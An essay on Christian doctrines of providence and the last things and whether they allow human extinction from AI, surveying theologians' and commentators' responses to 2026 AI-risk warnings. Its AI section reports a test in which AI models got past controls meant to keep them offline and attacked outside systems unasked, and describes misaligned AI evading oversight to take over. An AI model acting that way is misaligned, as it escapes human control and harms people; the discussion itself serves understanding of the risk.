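# Providence, Christian hope and the risk of human extinction from AI

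## What are providence, eschatology and AI extinction risk?

Providence is God's continuing care for and government of the world, including human history. Eschatology is teaching about the last things: death, judgement, resurrection, and the end or renewal of the world. Christianity, Judaism and Islam each have versions of both, and for many centuries the two beliefs together made it hard to believe that humanity could simply die out. Since the mid-twentieth century, scientists and philosophers have argued that it could, and that people might cause this themselves, through nuclear weapons or, in more recent arguments, artificial intelligence (AI).

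Believers who hold that God governs history and has promised it an end disagree about whether humanity could end itself first. Some think God has promised that humanity will not die out before the appointed end, a claim we can call the survival guarantee. Anyone who holds it with complete confidence must put the chance that AI kills everyone before then at zero, whatever engineers report about their systems. Others think that God could permit such an end, or that nobody is entitled to assume he won't.

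### Providence

The word "providence" hardly appears in the Bible. Fergusson (2022), in *Providence*, finds the Greek term, *pronoia*, only twice in the New Testament, both times for human foresight. Early theologians borrowed it from Platonic and Stoic philosophers, who taught that a divine reason orders the world, and used it to argue against the Epicureans, who thought chance ultimately governed the world. The Stoics believed that fate determined every event, but Christian writers such as Clement of Alexandria and Origen rejected fatalism, defended human responsibility and stressed God's parental care for each person. They also taught that God's care always guides the world toward its final end.

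Theologians in the Reformed churches, the branch of Protestantism that follows Calvin, later divided providence into three parts. Preservation means that God keeps the created world in existence. Concurrence means that God cooperates with the actions of creatures, so that fire burns and people choose through powers he sustains. Government means that God directs all of creation towards his purposes. Extinction raises a different difficulty for each. God could preserve the world without preserving the humans in it. If he cooperates with every human act, he would seem to cooperate with an act that causes extinction. And if he directs history towards his purposes, it is hard to see what purpose he would serve by letting it end.

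Concurrence rests on a medieval distinction between God as the primary cause of everything and secondary causes, the created causes (including human choices) through which God brings about his purposes. On this account, a harvest is both the farmer's work and God's gift. The same reasoning applies to an arms race, which is harder to accept. That difficulty is one source of theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good and almighty God permits evil.

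Fergusson also distinguishes general providence, the order of nature, from special providence, particular acts such as the parting of the Red Sea. A believer who trusts God to save humanity from AI could mean either that God has arranged the world so that no invention can kill everyone, or that he would step in at the last moment. People do not always say which they expect.

### The last things

Christian eschatology centres on the Second Coming, or parousia, which is the return of Christ at the end of history. Christians who expect this return disagree about when it will happen, and much of the disagreement is over Revelation 20, a chapter of the Bible that describes Christ reigning for a thousand years.

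Premillennialists believe that Christ will return before his thousand-year reign. On their view, the present age could end at any time, and many of them expect it to end soon. Postmillennialists believe that he will return after the reign. They usually understand it as a long age of Christian success within ordinary history, so they tend to expect history to continue for centuries, perhaps far longer. Amillennialists don't expect a literal thousand-year reign. They read the thousand years as a symbol, most often of the present age of the church, and set no length for it, so the end could come tomorrow or in a hundred thousand years.

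In all three schemes Christ's return closes the present age, and none of them includes a long period in which the earth continues without people. That omission does not settle whether such a period is ruled out by a promise. Some biblical predictions are also conditional prophecies, whose fulfilment depends on how their hearers respond. Jonah, for example, announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but the people repent and God spares the city.

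### What counts as extinction

Extinction means the death of every human being, which would be hard to bring about. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species* that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across the wide range of environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. It would also have to overcome people's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it.

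Existential risk is a wider term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a threat of the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or of the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" for desirable development. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers would qualify even if some people survived. The survival guarantee does not rule out such a collapse, since a few thousand survivors would satisfy it. A believer could therefore hold it firmly and still worry about most existential catastrophes. The theological question is about human beings, but Bostrom's definition, read strictly, concerns intelligent life in general, so it might not cover a future in which thriving machines had replaced us.

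Most concern about human extinction is with anthropogenic risks, those that humans cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 per year. Much of the writing on anthropogenic risks comes from supporters or critics of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), among the best-known books in the field, draws on longtermism, the view that positively influencing the distant future is a key moral priority of our time. The book counts the loss of all the good that a long future might have held among the harms of extinction.

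### Why extinction was long unthinkable

People have always told stories about the end of the world. According to the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, the extinction of humanity is a much newer idea, because in the older stories meaning survives in an afterlife, in the gods or in a world reborn. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, Moynihan (2020) traces the old confidence that meaning would survive to what historians call the principle of plenitude, the assumption that a well-ordered world leaves no kind of being permanently missing. Plato wrote of cataclysms that destroyed earlier humanities, but as episodes in an endless cycle. Lucretius thought that our world might die and that what was lost would be replaced in time.

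Medieval philosophers came closer to the idea of human extinction. Around 1300, Christian and Islamic thinkers began to reason about worlds that God could have made but did not. Theologians such as William of Ockham imagined a world without human minds, but they were sure God would never create it. Seventeenth-century astronomy showed that planets and suns could perish, but even this did little to disturb people, since most assumed that the universe was full of other inhabited worlds.

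Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of the same subject, gives Christianity a larger role. Some ancient Greeks believed that humanity could go extinct temporarily. Xenophanes, who knew of marine fossils found on Mediterranean islands, concluded that floods periodically destroy all human life and that it always returns. In Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), Torres argues that Christianity made even temporary extinction unthinkable, for two reasons. Christians believed that each human being is immortal, so humanity, the sum of all humans, must be immortal too. They also believed that God's plan ends in a last judgement that rewards the righteous and punishes the wicked, which cannot happen without people to judge.

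Neither reason quite guarantees that humanity will survive. Souls could outlive bodies even if no living people remained on earth. A last judgement requires that people have existed, but it does not by itself require that anyone still be alive when it begins, since on the usual Christian view God raises the dead for it. Torres describes a climate of belief in which hardly anyone raised the question, and theologians had little occasion to defend an answer.

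The idea that species could die out gained acceptance slowly. Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley suggested in the 1680s that geological cataclysms had wiped out whole species, but few agreed. By 1800 Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct prehistoric species. Maheshwari's *Thomas Moynihan*, a review of Moynihan's book *X-Risk*, explains that such fossils counted against Leibniz's idea that ours is the best possible world, and so opened the possibility that humanity's continued existence is an accident. Later, the palaeontologist Louis Dollo proposed the law of irreversibility, which holds that organisms never return to a former state. This removed the comfort of thinking that humanity would evolve again if it died out.

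Moynihan and Torres give different dates for when people began to see human extinction as a real possibility. Moynihan finds early statements of the modern idea in the eighteenth century. Baron d'Holbach, for example, wrote in the 1770s that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would disappear for good. Torres dates the change to the nineteenth century, when religious belief weakened among the educated and physicists worked out from the second law of thermodynamics that the sun must eventually burn out. In both accounts, confidence in a morally guaranteed universe had to fade before extinction could seem like a real prospect. Believers can fairly reply that this history of how the idea spread does not show the older confidence was wrong.

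### The power to do it

The death of the sun was millions of years away and would be nobody's fault. Nuclear weapons meant that humans could cause their own extinction, and soon. Bertrand Russell warned within weeks of Hiroshima that mankind would have to choose between perishing and acquiring some common sense. But Torres finds that for about a decade most people saw the atomic bomb as just a more powerful weapon, able to ruin civilisation but not to wipe out humanity.

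The hydrogen bomb changed that view, especially the Castle Bravo test, which the United States carried out in the Marshall Islands in 1954. The explosion was two and a half times as large as its designers expected, and monitors detected radioactive particles from it in North America, India, Europe and Australia. If one bomb could do this, a war with many might poison the whole planet. On 23 December that year, Russell told a radio audience of around eight million that if many hydrogen bombs were used, the result would be "universal death", quick for a lucky minority and slow for everyone else.

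People had always known that each of them would die, but in a 1956 book the German philosopher Günther Anders wrote that humanity as a whole had become "killable". He later dated this new age from the day of Hiroshima, whether or not people understood the change at the time. He also contrasted the nuclear threat with Christian hope. Jewish and Christian writers had expected an apocalypse that would lead to the kingdom of God, whereas nuclear war threatened what Anders called an "apocalypse without kingdom", an end with nothing after it. Torres (2024) uses that phrase as the title of the opening chapter of *Human Extinction*.

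Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, brought the argument to a wide public with *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). Moynihan lists the book among the landmarks because it addressed the loss of the whole human future as well as the deaths of the living. Schell admitted that nobody knew whether a nuclear war would kill everyone, but he argued that people should treat the possibility as they would a certainty because the entire species was at stake. Within a few years, the theologian Gordon Kaufman argued that humanity's new power to destroy itself called for a different doctrine of providence.

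Later research suggests that the physical effects of nuclear war would be less severe than Russell feared. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports one estimate that a war between Russia and the United States would kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke dimmed the sun, but notes that another team of modellers expects much less smoke. He judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. A believer in the survival guarantee can therefore accept nearly everything that current nuclear research predicts, but the risk from AI is harder to reconcile with that belief.

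### AI and the warnings of September 2026

ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe. People could use AI to wage more destructive wars. AI could speed up other sciences, such as biology, until no one could understand or govern the dangers. Or people could lose control of an artificial general intelligence, an autonomous system that reasons and plans better than any human. Researchers discuss loss of control the most, and it has the most direct link to extinction. The difficulty is alignment, which means making a system's goals match human ones. A powerful system with slightly wrong goals might treat human oversight as an obstacle, get round it, and then alter the earth's environment on a large scale for its own ends. This could kill everyone as a side effect. Unlike a bomb, a planning system might also look for survivors and adapt to what they do, which is why this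 scenario conflicts with the survival guarantee when most others do not.

The subject reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. In his post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Hubinger wrote of the chance that all humans die, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*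 (2026) reports that Hubinger also said current risks are low.

An estimate like this is a personal judgement by someone close to the work. There are no past cases from which to calculate it, and informed people differ widely. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC the same week that ten per cent was reasonable. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his own probability for literal extinction, though he saw several ways things could go badly. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that many research leaders think such outcomes highly unlikely. Some of the security specialists interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) regarded the incidents so far as a faster form of an old computer-security problem.

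The incident that most alarmed the insiders took place in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets without being asked to, and warns that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could have done "catastrophic damage". His other reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build stronger AI. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about that summer and could outrun human understanding and control. He suggests that a takeover of the entire internet, costing hundreds of billions of dollars, might be possible within six to twelve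 months. That is far short of extinction, but he expects the scale of possible damage to keep growing if safeguards do not. He proposes independent evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

In November, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do, and that the right choices can make it very small. If he is right, the danger comes almost entirely from human choices, which theologians class as secondary causes. It is then also a matter of stewardship, the view that humans hold the earth and their powers in trust from God and must answer for their use. Christians differed in their response to the warnings, and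 the scientists and ministers quoted in Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* disagreed over how seriously to take talk of extinction.

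## How have Christian thinkers answered warnings that AI could end humanity?

Christians began to answer the September warnings within days, mostly in interviews, opinion columns and blog posts. Vatican officials and American evangelical leaders had already taken positions in 2025, more than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. A writer's worried or calm tone is a poor guide to their reasoning, and several of the calmest writers give reasons that an atheist could accept as written.

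### Doubts about the risk itself

In the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, three scientists told Evangelicals Now, a British newspaper, that they doubted AI would kill everyone. None of them gave a promise from God as his reason.

Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about AI companies' motives for urging caution just as their investments and share prices looked shaky. That is a fair reason to discount a chief executive's warnings, but a weaker reason to discount those of a researcher who has just given up his job. Merrifield added that people outside the companies had been calling for caution for years, and he also thinks that AI "potentially endangers much".

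John Wyatt, a research scientist who belongs to the AI Christian Partnership, said that the possibility of human extinction "seems overblown", but he had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. Someone who believes that God guarantees humanity's survival would also expect humanity to survive, but Wyatt's remarks are a judgement about the technology.

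David Watts, a biophysicist and materials scientist, went further and called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". Materialism is the view that everything real, including the mind, is physical. If it is true, the brain is a complicated arrangement of matter, and nothing in principle stops engineers from building a better mind than ours. Most Christians reject materialism, so this is the only one of the three scientific doubts with a religious premise behind it.

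That premise is not enough to support his conclusion. The warnings do not depend on superintelligence being inevitable, since Evan Hubinger gave only a probability of extinction. A system that can plan, deceive people and break into computers could also be dangerous whether or not it has anything like a mind, so a Christian could believe that no machine will ever have a soul and still expect one to get out of control.

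Other Christian thinkers have also denied that AI is truly intelligent while still seeing it as dangerous. Two departments of the Holy See wrote in a footnote to *Antiqua et nova* (2025), their document on human and artificial intelligence, that even an artificial general intelligence that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature", but they also took the risk to human survival seriously. The Oxford mathematician and Christian apologist John Lennox thinks that AI only simulates human intelligence, but he too warned that a useful tool can become a bad master (Klett, *AI could become a 'very dangerous master', warns John Lennox*). His main worry was that young people who rely on chatbots will stop reading, and so stop reading the Bible.

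Watts also argued that machines could replace humanity completely only by means of robots, which need electricity, whereas people lived without it for millennia. He thought it likely that superintelligent robots, having learned human selfishness from the internet, would split into factions and threaten each other with mutual destruction. Dependence on electricity does give a machine a reason to wait, because if it killed everyone before it had robots to run the power stations, it would soon stop working. But this doesn't protect people from a machine that has waited, or from one that makes a mistake. Killing people also doesn't require robots if AI can help to design a biological weapon. And it is hard to see why people would be safer during a war between machines.

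### Those who take the warnings seriously

Russell Moore, an American evangelical columnist, distrusts the same executives as Merrifield but is readier to believe their warnings. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, Moore (2026) asks why no one cares when the heads of the most influential companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control. A company's financial interests might lead it to exaggerate the danger to make its product look powerful, or to play the danger down to keep regulators away. Merrifield's suspicion is therefore a reason to look for better evidence rather than to think the risk is small.

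Moore had already compared AI with nuclear weapons that spring, in *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI* (Moore, 2026). He warned of an arms race far exceeding nuclear proliferation, because "Nuclear weapons, after all, cannot design other nuclear weapons." He did not think the United States could solve the problem by outlawing AI on its own. He argued that this, like giving up nuclear weapons alone, would leave the country and its allies at the mercy of hostile states that kept theirs.

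*Bring AI under human control*, an editorial in the British Catholic weekly The Tablet, argued more cautiously that politicians had to take note even if insiders' assessment of the risk was exaggerated. Jonathan Schell had reasoned in much the same way about nuclear war. One advantage of this argument is that nobody needs to settle the odds first. Evangelicals Now reported that 70 British MPs and peers from several parties had asked the prime minister to adopt a bill on superintelligence and seek an international ban.

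Some church leaders reached a similar position well before the alarm of 2026. A group of evangelical leaders headed by Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump in May 2025, according to William Jones's essay *God, Humanity and AI* (2025), republished on a Seventh-day Adventist website. The leaders wanted rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

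The Vatican document *Antiqua et nova* discusses the threat to human survival in connection with autonomous weapons. According to the document, it is a small step from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and the resulting danger to humanity's survival "demands serious attention". The document describes misuse by malicious people as the more immediate concern.

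Jones takes loss of control as seriously as any of the AI researchers, and says that superhuman autonomous systems would be uncontrollable by nature. He wants some combination of licensing, safety standards and legal liability for the companies. He also draws on a belief absent from the engineers' warnings, that God made human beings in his image. Jones reports that some influential people in technology are open to humans giving way to a "successor species" of machines. He asks why humans should have priority at all if nobody bears God's image. For those who share the belief, this is a good theological reason to want humanity to survive, but it doesn't show whether humanity will.

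Other Christian writers accept the warnings and call for biblical wisdom. Erica Mendel, in The Patriot Post's *The Wisdom of Ecclesiastes for the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), starts from Coxon's warning and from the resignation of David Robinson, who had led safety reports at OpenAI and wrote that the future depends on wisdom Silicon Valley lacks. Mendel replies that such wisdom has only one source, and quotes Proverbs on searching for it as for silver. She hopes that the people running AI laboratories will seek it as eagerly as they seek profit and victory. Perhaps they should, but wise engineers would still need a method for aligning AI, which Proverbs does not provide.

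### Christ has the last word

The clearest religious reassurance came from Joseph Mattera, an opinion contributor, in The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026). Mattera argues that only God has the right to decide whether the human race continues. He says that God intervenes when collective rebellion threatens divine purposes, as at Babel, and that history ends with the victory of Christ, the resurrection and a renewed creation. Mattera writes that God's purpose will prevail, whatever AI companies and governments plan.

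Mattera's reference to a last word could mean that AI will never kill everyone, or that it could but God would raise the dead, so extinction would not be permanent. On balance, he seems to mean that AI cannot kill everyone, which is the survival guarantee or very close to it. He grants that people could cause enormous devastation, and gives nuclear weapons as proof, but he cites a saying of Jesus that God will cut short the worst days so that some people survive. He also denies that the Bible's story ends with machines wiping us out.

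However, several of his sentences support only the weaker claim. As he says, no corporation has the moral authority to end the human race, but people can kill without moral authority, as murderers do. He describes God as able to limit human destruction, which does not amount to a promise that God will. His statement that humanity cannot "ultimately overthrow the sovereign purposes of God" would still be true if everyone died and God then raised them all.

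In a Christian Post column, Mattera tells believers to interpret history "eschatologically rather than technologically", meaning by where God is taking it rather than by what the newest machines can do. The column's introductory question is how Christians can capture the technology for the glory of God and the advancement of the Gospel. Mattera evidently expects them to use AI, and he calls human beings stewards of creation. Christians could follow his advice whether they support or oppose slowing AI development.

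The book of Revelation describes an image of a beast that speaks and demands worship, and some Christians wonder whether AI could produce it. *Should Christians be scared of AI?*, from the American online ministry Compelling Truth, answers that believers need not fear even if it does, because God is in control and death cannot keep them from eternity with him. This comfort is the same whether one person dies or everyone does, so it gives no grounds for thinking that extinction is unlikely.

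Belief in a promised end can also lead people to expect the worst. In Catholic Stand's *AI and Babel*, a columnist admits to having been tempted to see AI as a prelude to apocalypse. The columnist calls the result "Christian fatalism", the conviction that machines will be our undoing because Scripture must be fulfilled, and mocks the idea of a "God-given duty to stand back and watch". Mattera and the fatalists both appeal to biblical prophecy but draw nearly opposite forecasts from it.

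### From the machine to its makers

Many Christian writers think that talk of rebellious machines misplaces the danger. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, published three days before Coxon resigned, the biblical scholar James McGrath, writing as religionprof (2026), said he was more worried that "humans will treat the work of their hands as divine", which the Bible calls idolatry, than that AI would become sentient and rebel. A week later, in *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI agents are not Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and pointed readers to "the Humans Holding the Keys".

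McGrath is right that people build these systems and decide what to connect them to. But a misaligned system can do great harm without being sentient or rebellious. Idolatry could make such harm more likely, because people who regard a machine as a god are unlikely to switch it off.

In *Why AI Needs Limits*, Henry Karlson (2026) uses an old story to connect human fault with the runaway machine. A sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and then cannot make it stop. Karlson says we are living out this story by building AI agents without knowing how to control them. The apprentice is foolish rather than wicked, and the broom has no malice.

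Christians most often turn to the Bible story of the Tower of Babel. In Genesis 11 the people of the earth share one language and start to build a tower to the heavens to make a name for themselves, until God confuses their speech and scatters them. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, told Evangelicals Now that human beings have used technology ever since to seek fame and fortune, and to find "security outside God". He also saw a lot of hype about AI, both from companies that want money to build a utopia and from people who fear Armageddon, and advised caution. Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister who works on AI ethics, also saw human overreach in the story but took hope from it, because God's plans for humanity continue afterwards.

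Moore reads Babel as a story about panic more than arrogance. The builders want glory but also fear being scattered, and he sees the same mixture in technology leaders who dream of uploading their brains while building bunkers. He considers the confusion of languages an act of mercy. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) presents Nehemiah's rebuilding of the walls of Jerusalem, where each family took responsibility for one section, as the alternative to Babel. He gives scientists, entrepreneurs, legislators and churches their own sections of the wall today. He is troubled that private companies now hold more technological power than many governments, and he asks Christians neither to condone "naïve enthusiasms" nor to "fuel unfounded fears".

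Babel suits these purposes well, but it is an odd precedent for extinction because nobody in the story dies. The builders lose their project and their common language, and their descendants fill the earth. Mattera takes the story as evidence that God stops dangerous projects in time, but one intervention does not establish a rule, and the tower threatened nobody's life. The Bible's case of near-extinction is the Flood, which Genesis says God caused.

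### Who argues the doctrinal question?

Mattera is nearly alone among these writers in arguing from Scripture that machines will not exterminate humanity. Merrifield, Wyatt and Watts do not need this argument, because they doubt the danger on other grounds. The evangelical leaders who wrote to Trump could make their request without deciding what God would do if Trump refused. Writers who trace the danger to pride or idolatry explain why people might build something terrible, and can leave open whether God would stop them. Jones observes that religious scholarship has only just begun to respond to AI, and a newspaper interview is a poor place to work out a doctrine of providence.

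The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* gives part of an answer, almost in passing. Quoting Pope Francis, it says that people are free to turn their intelligence towards "decadence and mutual destruction". It then calls for a clear stand against technologies that threaten human life, to keep humanity from "spiraling into self-destruction". It doesn't define self-destruction, which might stop short of the death of everyone. Still, it reads as though the outcome depends on what people do, and it mentions no promise that would prevent the worst. A Catholic who agreed with it and an evangelical who agreed with Mattera could sign the same letter about AI safety, yet disagree about whether anyone would survive if governments ignored the letter.

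## Do the Bible and the creeds promise that humanity will survive until the end?

No verse in the Bible says outright that human beings will never wipe themselves out. People who believe in the survival guarantee have to infer it, and the best inference starts from the Apostles' Creed and the Nicene Creed, two short statements of belief that many churches recite in worship. Both say that Christ will come to judge the living and the dead. The argument runs as follows:

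1. Christ will return to judge the living and the dead.
2. Some people will therefore be alive when he returns.
3. Humanity therefore cannot die out before then.

If some people will be alive when Christ returns, humanity can't have died out before then, unless God makes new people after the extinction. But it's unclear whether the creeds commit anyone to believing that people will be alive at his return.

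### Who are the living?

When the creeds say that Christ will judge "the living and the dead", they might be saying that his authority extends to everyone, including those who have died, without promising that anyone will be alive when he returns. A legal will can similarly leave a house "to my surviving children" without promising that any child will survive. In the *Enchiridion*, his handbook of doctrine from about 420, Augustine says that "the living" may mean either the people Christ finds still alive or the righteous, with "the dead" meaning the wicked. On the second reading, the creed makes no prediction about survivors.

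Paul's letters give stronger support for the view that humanity will survive until the end. In 1 Thessalonians 4:17 he writes that those "who are alive, who are left" will join the risen dead in the clouds to meet the Lord. Paul was consoling people who feared that their dead friends would miss Christ's return, not forecasting how many humans would remain. He also wrote "we", as though he might still be alive then, but he died more than nineteen centuries ago. Still, his consolation assumes that some people will be alive to meet Christ alongside the dead, and in 1 Corinthians 15:51 he says that not everyone will die. A Christian who trusts Paul about the end therefore has a decent reason to expect people to be alive when it comes.

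In Matthew 16:18 Jesus says that he will build his church and that "the gates of Hades will not prevail against it". Hades is the realm of the dead, so this can sound like a promise that the church will never die out. Catholics usually take it to mean that the church on earth will last until the end, which requires that there always be living Christians, not just living people. But many Christians count the faithful dead as part of the church, and death would not have defeated a church that existed only in heaven.

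Matthew 24:22 comes closest to mentioning extinction. Jesus describes suffering so bad that if it went on "no human being would be saved", and adds that God will shorten it for the sake of the elect, his chosen people. Joseph Mattera, in The Christian Post, concludes that God limits catastrophes, whether the chapter is about the end of the age or the Roman destruction of Jerusalem in the year 70. The difference between these readings matters more than Mattera allows, because if Jesus meant the siege of Jerusalem, "no human being" covers the people caught up in it, and the verse contains no promise about the rest of the world. A few verses earlier, Jesus tells people in Judea to flee to the mountains and to pray that they won't have to do so in winter or on a sabbath, which suits a siege better than a danger to the whole species.

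If he meant the end of the age, the verse supports the guarantee. It also implies that everyone would die if God did not step in, so a believer who relies on it can't say that human extinction is physically impossible.

### The promises to Noah

Readers often find a separate guarantee in God's promises after the Flood. In Genesis 8:21 he promises never again to destroy all living creatures "as I have done". In the next verse he adds that seedtime and harvest, summer and winter, day and night will not cease while the earth remains. In Genesis 9:11 he promises that a flood will never again destroy all life.

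These promises are narrower than they sound. "While the earth remains" doesn't specify how long that will be, and Genesis 9:11 rules out only destruction by flood. In Genesis 8:21 God promises not to destroy every living creature again himself, but he doesn't promise to prevent humans from causing such destruction. A few verses later he warns Noah that he will demand a reckoning from anyone who sheds human blood, so he evidently expects people to go on killing each other.

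Genesis 8:22 promises that "seedtime and harvest" will continue for as long as the earth does. This is the phrase in the verse that best supports a guarantee of human survival, because crops need farmers. But Genesis does not apply the promise that strictly. In Genesis 45:6 Joseph tells his brothers to expect five more years of famine with neither ploughing nor harvest. The verse is easier to read as a promise that nature will keep its regular rhythm, which is only weak evidence that there will always be people.

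2 Peter 3:6–7 says that water destroyed the world of Noah's time and that God is keeping the present heavens and earth for fire on the day of judgement. Evidently the writer also understood God's promise to Noah narrowly and did not think it ruled out every other kind of destruction. But the fire comes from God at the judgement, so the passage gives no example of humans ending history early. The writer brings up the Flood to answer "scoffers", who say that everything has carried on unchanged since creation and conclude that Christ isn't coming. It would be odd to use the same Flood to argue that everything will carry on.

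Jewish interpreters have argued about how far God's oath extends, and Christian philosophers have also doubted that it covers every disaster. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, applies Thomas Aquinas's ethics to human extinction and finds little reason in Genesis 9:11 for confidence that humanity will survive. That seems right. His evidence that the Bible points towards extinction is weaker. He says that many biblical visions of the end point to humans exterminating themselves, and cites Revelation 20, where the nations gather for war just before earth and heaven vanish. But before they vanish, God ends the war by sending fire from heaven to consume the attackers, while the believers they have surrounded are apparently still alive.

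### Genesis in a congressional hearing

On 25 March 2009, at a US House subcommittee hearing on adapting to climate change, John Shimkus, a Republican from Illinois, read out Genesis 8:21–22 in his opening statement and called it "the infallible word of God". He then read a verse from Matthew 24 in which angels gather the elect, and concluded, "The earth will end only when God declares it is time to be over." He said that neither human beings nor a flood would destroy it (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Preparing for Climate Change*, 2012).

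Neither passage contains the claim about human beings. In Genesis, God promises what he himself will not do, and the verse from Matthew describes what angels will do at the end.

Shimkus's conclusion also did not address the warnings the subcommittee had just heard. Its chairman, Edward Markey, had said that the Maldives could go under the sea, that 250 million people in Africa could face greater water stress by 2020, and that continued warming would put 30 to 40 per cent of species at risk of extinction. All of this could happen without God breaking his promise not to destroy the earth. The policy question was how much damage to prevent or prepare for, and a promise that the planet will survive is almost no help in answering it.

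It is hard to tell how much the promise influenced Shimkus's politics. *God Will Not Allow Global Warming Proclaims Rep. John Shimkus* (2010), from the climate campaign site DeSmog, gives his belief as the reason he opposed cap and trade, a system that limits emissions through permits that companies can buy and sell. It also reports that he restated his view to Politico while seeking to become chairman of the full committee. But at the 2009 hearing, right after citing Scripture, he argued that the air had held about ten times as much carbon dioxide in the age of the dinosaurs, that cap and trade would hurt the poor, and that clean-air rules had closed four mines in Illinois. Someone with those opinions might well have voted the same way without believing that Genesis contained such a promise.

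The Jewish Standard's *But God promised* reports that Shimkus came back from a visit to the thawing tundra convinced that climate change was real, but still certain that God would not let the water flood the land. He accepted the danger but relied on God's promise to limit how bad it could get. A legislator could likewise accept that an AI system might do great harm, but leave the worst case out of the plans.

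### A priest and a former Catholic disagree

The most direct argument about whether the creeds allow human extinction took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online forum for supporters of that movement. On 3 November 2022, Peter Wygnański posted *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk* there under the name Peter Wyg. He is a Catholic priest with a background in electronic engineering, and Durham University lists him as a doctoral student in theology. The post contained an essay he had written for a Catholic publication, *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*.

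Wygnański argues that theology has to take account of humanity's power to destroy itself, which he calls *potestas annihilationis*, a term taken from Günther Anders. The church worked out its doctrines when no generation could do much to the whole human future, so believers could only trust God with it. He thinks this left theologians with an unexamined "presumption that humanity will persevere until some appointed end moment". He argues that they can give it up without giving up the faith, citing John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century cardinal, who held that doctrine can reach new conclusions as long as its principles stay the same.

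Wygnański's main argument compares humanity to a person. God calls each of us to a particular life, and we can waste it. He pictures the species as a young believer with "both a vocation to sanctity and the capacity to squander it". If humanity squandered its calling by killing itself off, the cause might be human failure alone, and Christians could not assume that this was the end Scripture foretells.

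A commenter who had grown up Catholic and left the faith replied with the argument from the creeds, citing 1 Thessalonians 4:17 and Matthew 16:18. The commenter wrote that the return of Christ is at the centre of Christianity and that "his creation must still be there when he returns". The commenter also argued that if providence protects anything, it must protect the species God made in his own image, and saw no way for Christianity, "while remaining Christian", to accept that humanity might annihilate itself.

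The commenter, an atheist, was arguing against a priest that Christianity guarantees humanity's survival until the end, but not to reassure anyone. For someone who takes the possibility of extinction seriously and doesn't believe in God, that guarantee is a reason to think Christianity is false.

Another participant saw less of a conflict. A person can be certain of finishing a comment and still have to write it, and God's promise could likewise come true through people's own efforts to prevent disaster. The former Catholic agreed that Christians believe in both providence and human agency, but said they also believe God is actively at work in the world. On that view, humanity's survival could not be a purely human achievement that God only foresaw.

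Wygnański replied that humanity's freedom to fail is an extension of each person's freedom to fail, and that believers have long lived with that tension. People of profound faith still look both ways before crossing the street. The commenter agreed about individuals but not about the species. Christians know from Scripture that individuals can be lost, and theologians then try to explain how this fits with God's hope of saving them. But Christians also know from Scripture that there will be people for Christ to judge, so asking how humanity might die out first means looking for a way that something God has revealed could be false. The commenter's closest comparison was Judas, who may have been free not to betray Jesus even though Jesus had said he would, but the commenter did not think the two cases were quite the same.

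The commenter's argument is stronger. A university can let any student fail and still make sure that it never runs out of students. God might likewise let any person waste their life and still have promised that the species will last, so the comparison with a person cannot show that he made no such promise. Wygnański also quotes Augustine's remark that someone who does not persevere "fails by his own fault", but this does not help him much. An Anglican commenter pointed out that by "fault" Augustine meant the inherited weakness of human nature, which can do good only through God's grace. If the same is true of the species, its survival depends on God's grace, and the question is still whether he has promised to give it.

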